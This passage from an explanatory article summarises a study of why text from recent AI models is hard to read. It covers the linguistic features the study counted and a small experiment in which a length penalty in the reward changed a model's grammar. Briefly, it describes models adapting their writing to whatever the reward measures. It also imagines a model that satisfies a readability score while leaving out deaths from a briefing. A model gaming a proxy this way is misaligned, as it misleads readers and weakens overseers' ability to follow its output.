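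Developers can also fail by leaving comprehension out of the objective. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) investigates a common complaint that text from recent AI models has become hard to follow. The study covered nine leading or nearly leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and five smaller ones. All the models held casual conversations and wrote school essays, and the first nine also fixed software bugs and discussed the fixes.

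The researchers counted features of the text that earlier experiments had linked to slower or more difficult reading, but did not test whether anyone understood it.

| Feature | Example from the paper | Why it can be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The usual word order changes, with no word to mark the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
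| Lifeless subject with a verb that suits a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use this distinction to work out who is doing what |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to remember "cat" until "is" |
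| Rare word pairs | "reader-patience budget" | Unexpected words take longer to read |

Clark and colleagues first compared the models' text with human writing. All nine leading models used more lifeless subjects of this kind and more rare word combinations than people did. However, the comparison for those two features covers only essays with high marks by American pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, and professional writers might also use more unusual phrases than schoolchildren. In conversation, most of the nine models also had longer distances between related words, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than film subtitles, whose lines are often short.

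For a second comparison, the researchers used a translation program to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model probably chose it when a more ordinary phrase was available. Nearly all the leading models' text lost rare word pairs, and most of it lost inanimate subjects and nouns used as verbs. Translation programs tend to make any text more conventional, which could exaggerate the effect. But text from the older Llama models and the basic version of another model, Olmo, lost few or no rare word pairs, so translation alone can't explain the whole difference.

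### Why training might make text harder to read

Clark and colleagues suggest that the cause is what developers now reward. People shape their language so that others can follow it, and a model that imitates human text picks up the same habits. Developers then train it further on mathematics, programming and long tasks using tools, where they may reward a correct answer or working code whether or not anyone can follow the wording. A model can also handle only a limited amount of text at once, which favours packing more information into fewer words.

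The Olmo models provide some support for this. The effects were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the basic version, and larger still in the version trained to reason. But these versions differ in more than one way, and the researchers could not observe the leading models during training.

They therefore ran a small experiment of their own. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Its reward was

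R = c × f − λ × length

where c is 1 if the sentence is correct, f is 1 if it has the right format, and both are otherwise 0. The length is in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and λ is the penalty for each one. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" are both correct, but the first is one token shorter and so earns slightly more.

People include or omit "that" depending on the context. When nothing held the model close to its original behaviour, even the smallest penalty, 0.01 per token, made it omit the word over 98% of the time. The usual penalty for straying from the original model slows this change. The paper derives that the odds of choosing a version one token shorter are eventually multiplied by e^(λ/β), where λ is the penalty per token and β is the strength of the penalty for straying. With β = 0.04, a model that originally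 omitted "that" half the time would end up omitting it 56% of the time if λ = 0.01, and 92% of the time if λ = 0.1.

The model also began to omit "that" in constructions absent from its training. But of four unrelated choices between a long and a short wording, only one shifted towards the short version, and only when the model was not constrained to stay close to its original behaviour.

This shows that a penalty on length can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for terse prose. It does not establish that such a penalty caused the difficult writing in commercial models, and the paper describes the result as a proof of concept. A missing "that" also hinders readers much less than a sentence full of unexplained technical terms. In the earlier experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, training only for correct answers made the solutions both longer and harder to follow, so text can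 also become unreadable without getting shorter when nothing in the reward depends on a reader.

This is the strongest practical argument for putting comprehension into the objective, even if doing so incurs some legibility tax. A developer who leaves it out still faces the risks of a bad proxy, because the model will adapt its writing to whatever the reward does measure. Difficult writing also need not be permanent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight of them the uncertainty ranges did not overlap. The paper does not identify what Anthropic changed, and the sample for each model was only ten conversations, five programming sessions and 70 essays.

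Rewarding models for avoiding the features that Clark and colleagues counted would be only a partial remedy, because the score would still be a readability formula. A model could restore every "that", break up its stacked nouns and keep related words together in a briefing that never mentions the patients who died before completing the course. The features do have better support than those in Flesch's formula, because experiments have connected them to how people process sentences. Clark and colleagues also cite work by Eric Martínez and colleagues, who attribute much of the difficulty of legal language to poor writing rather than specialised concepts.
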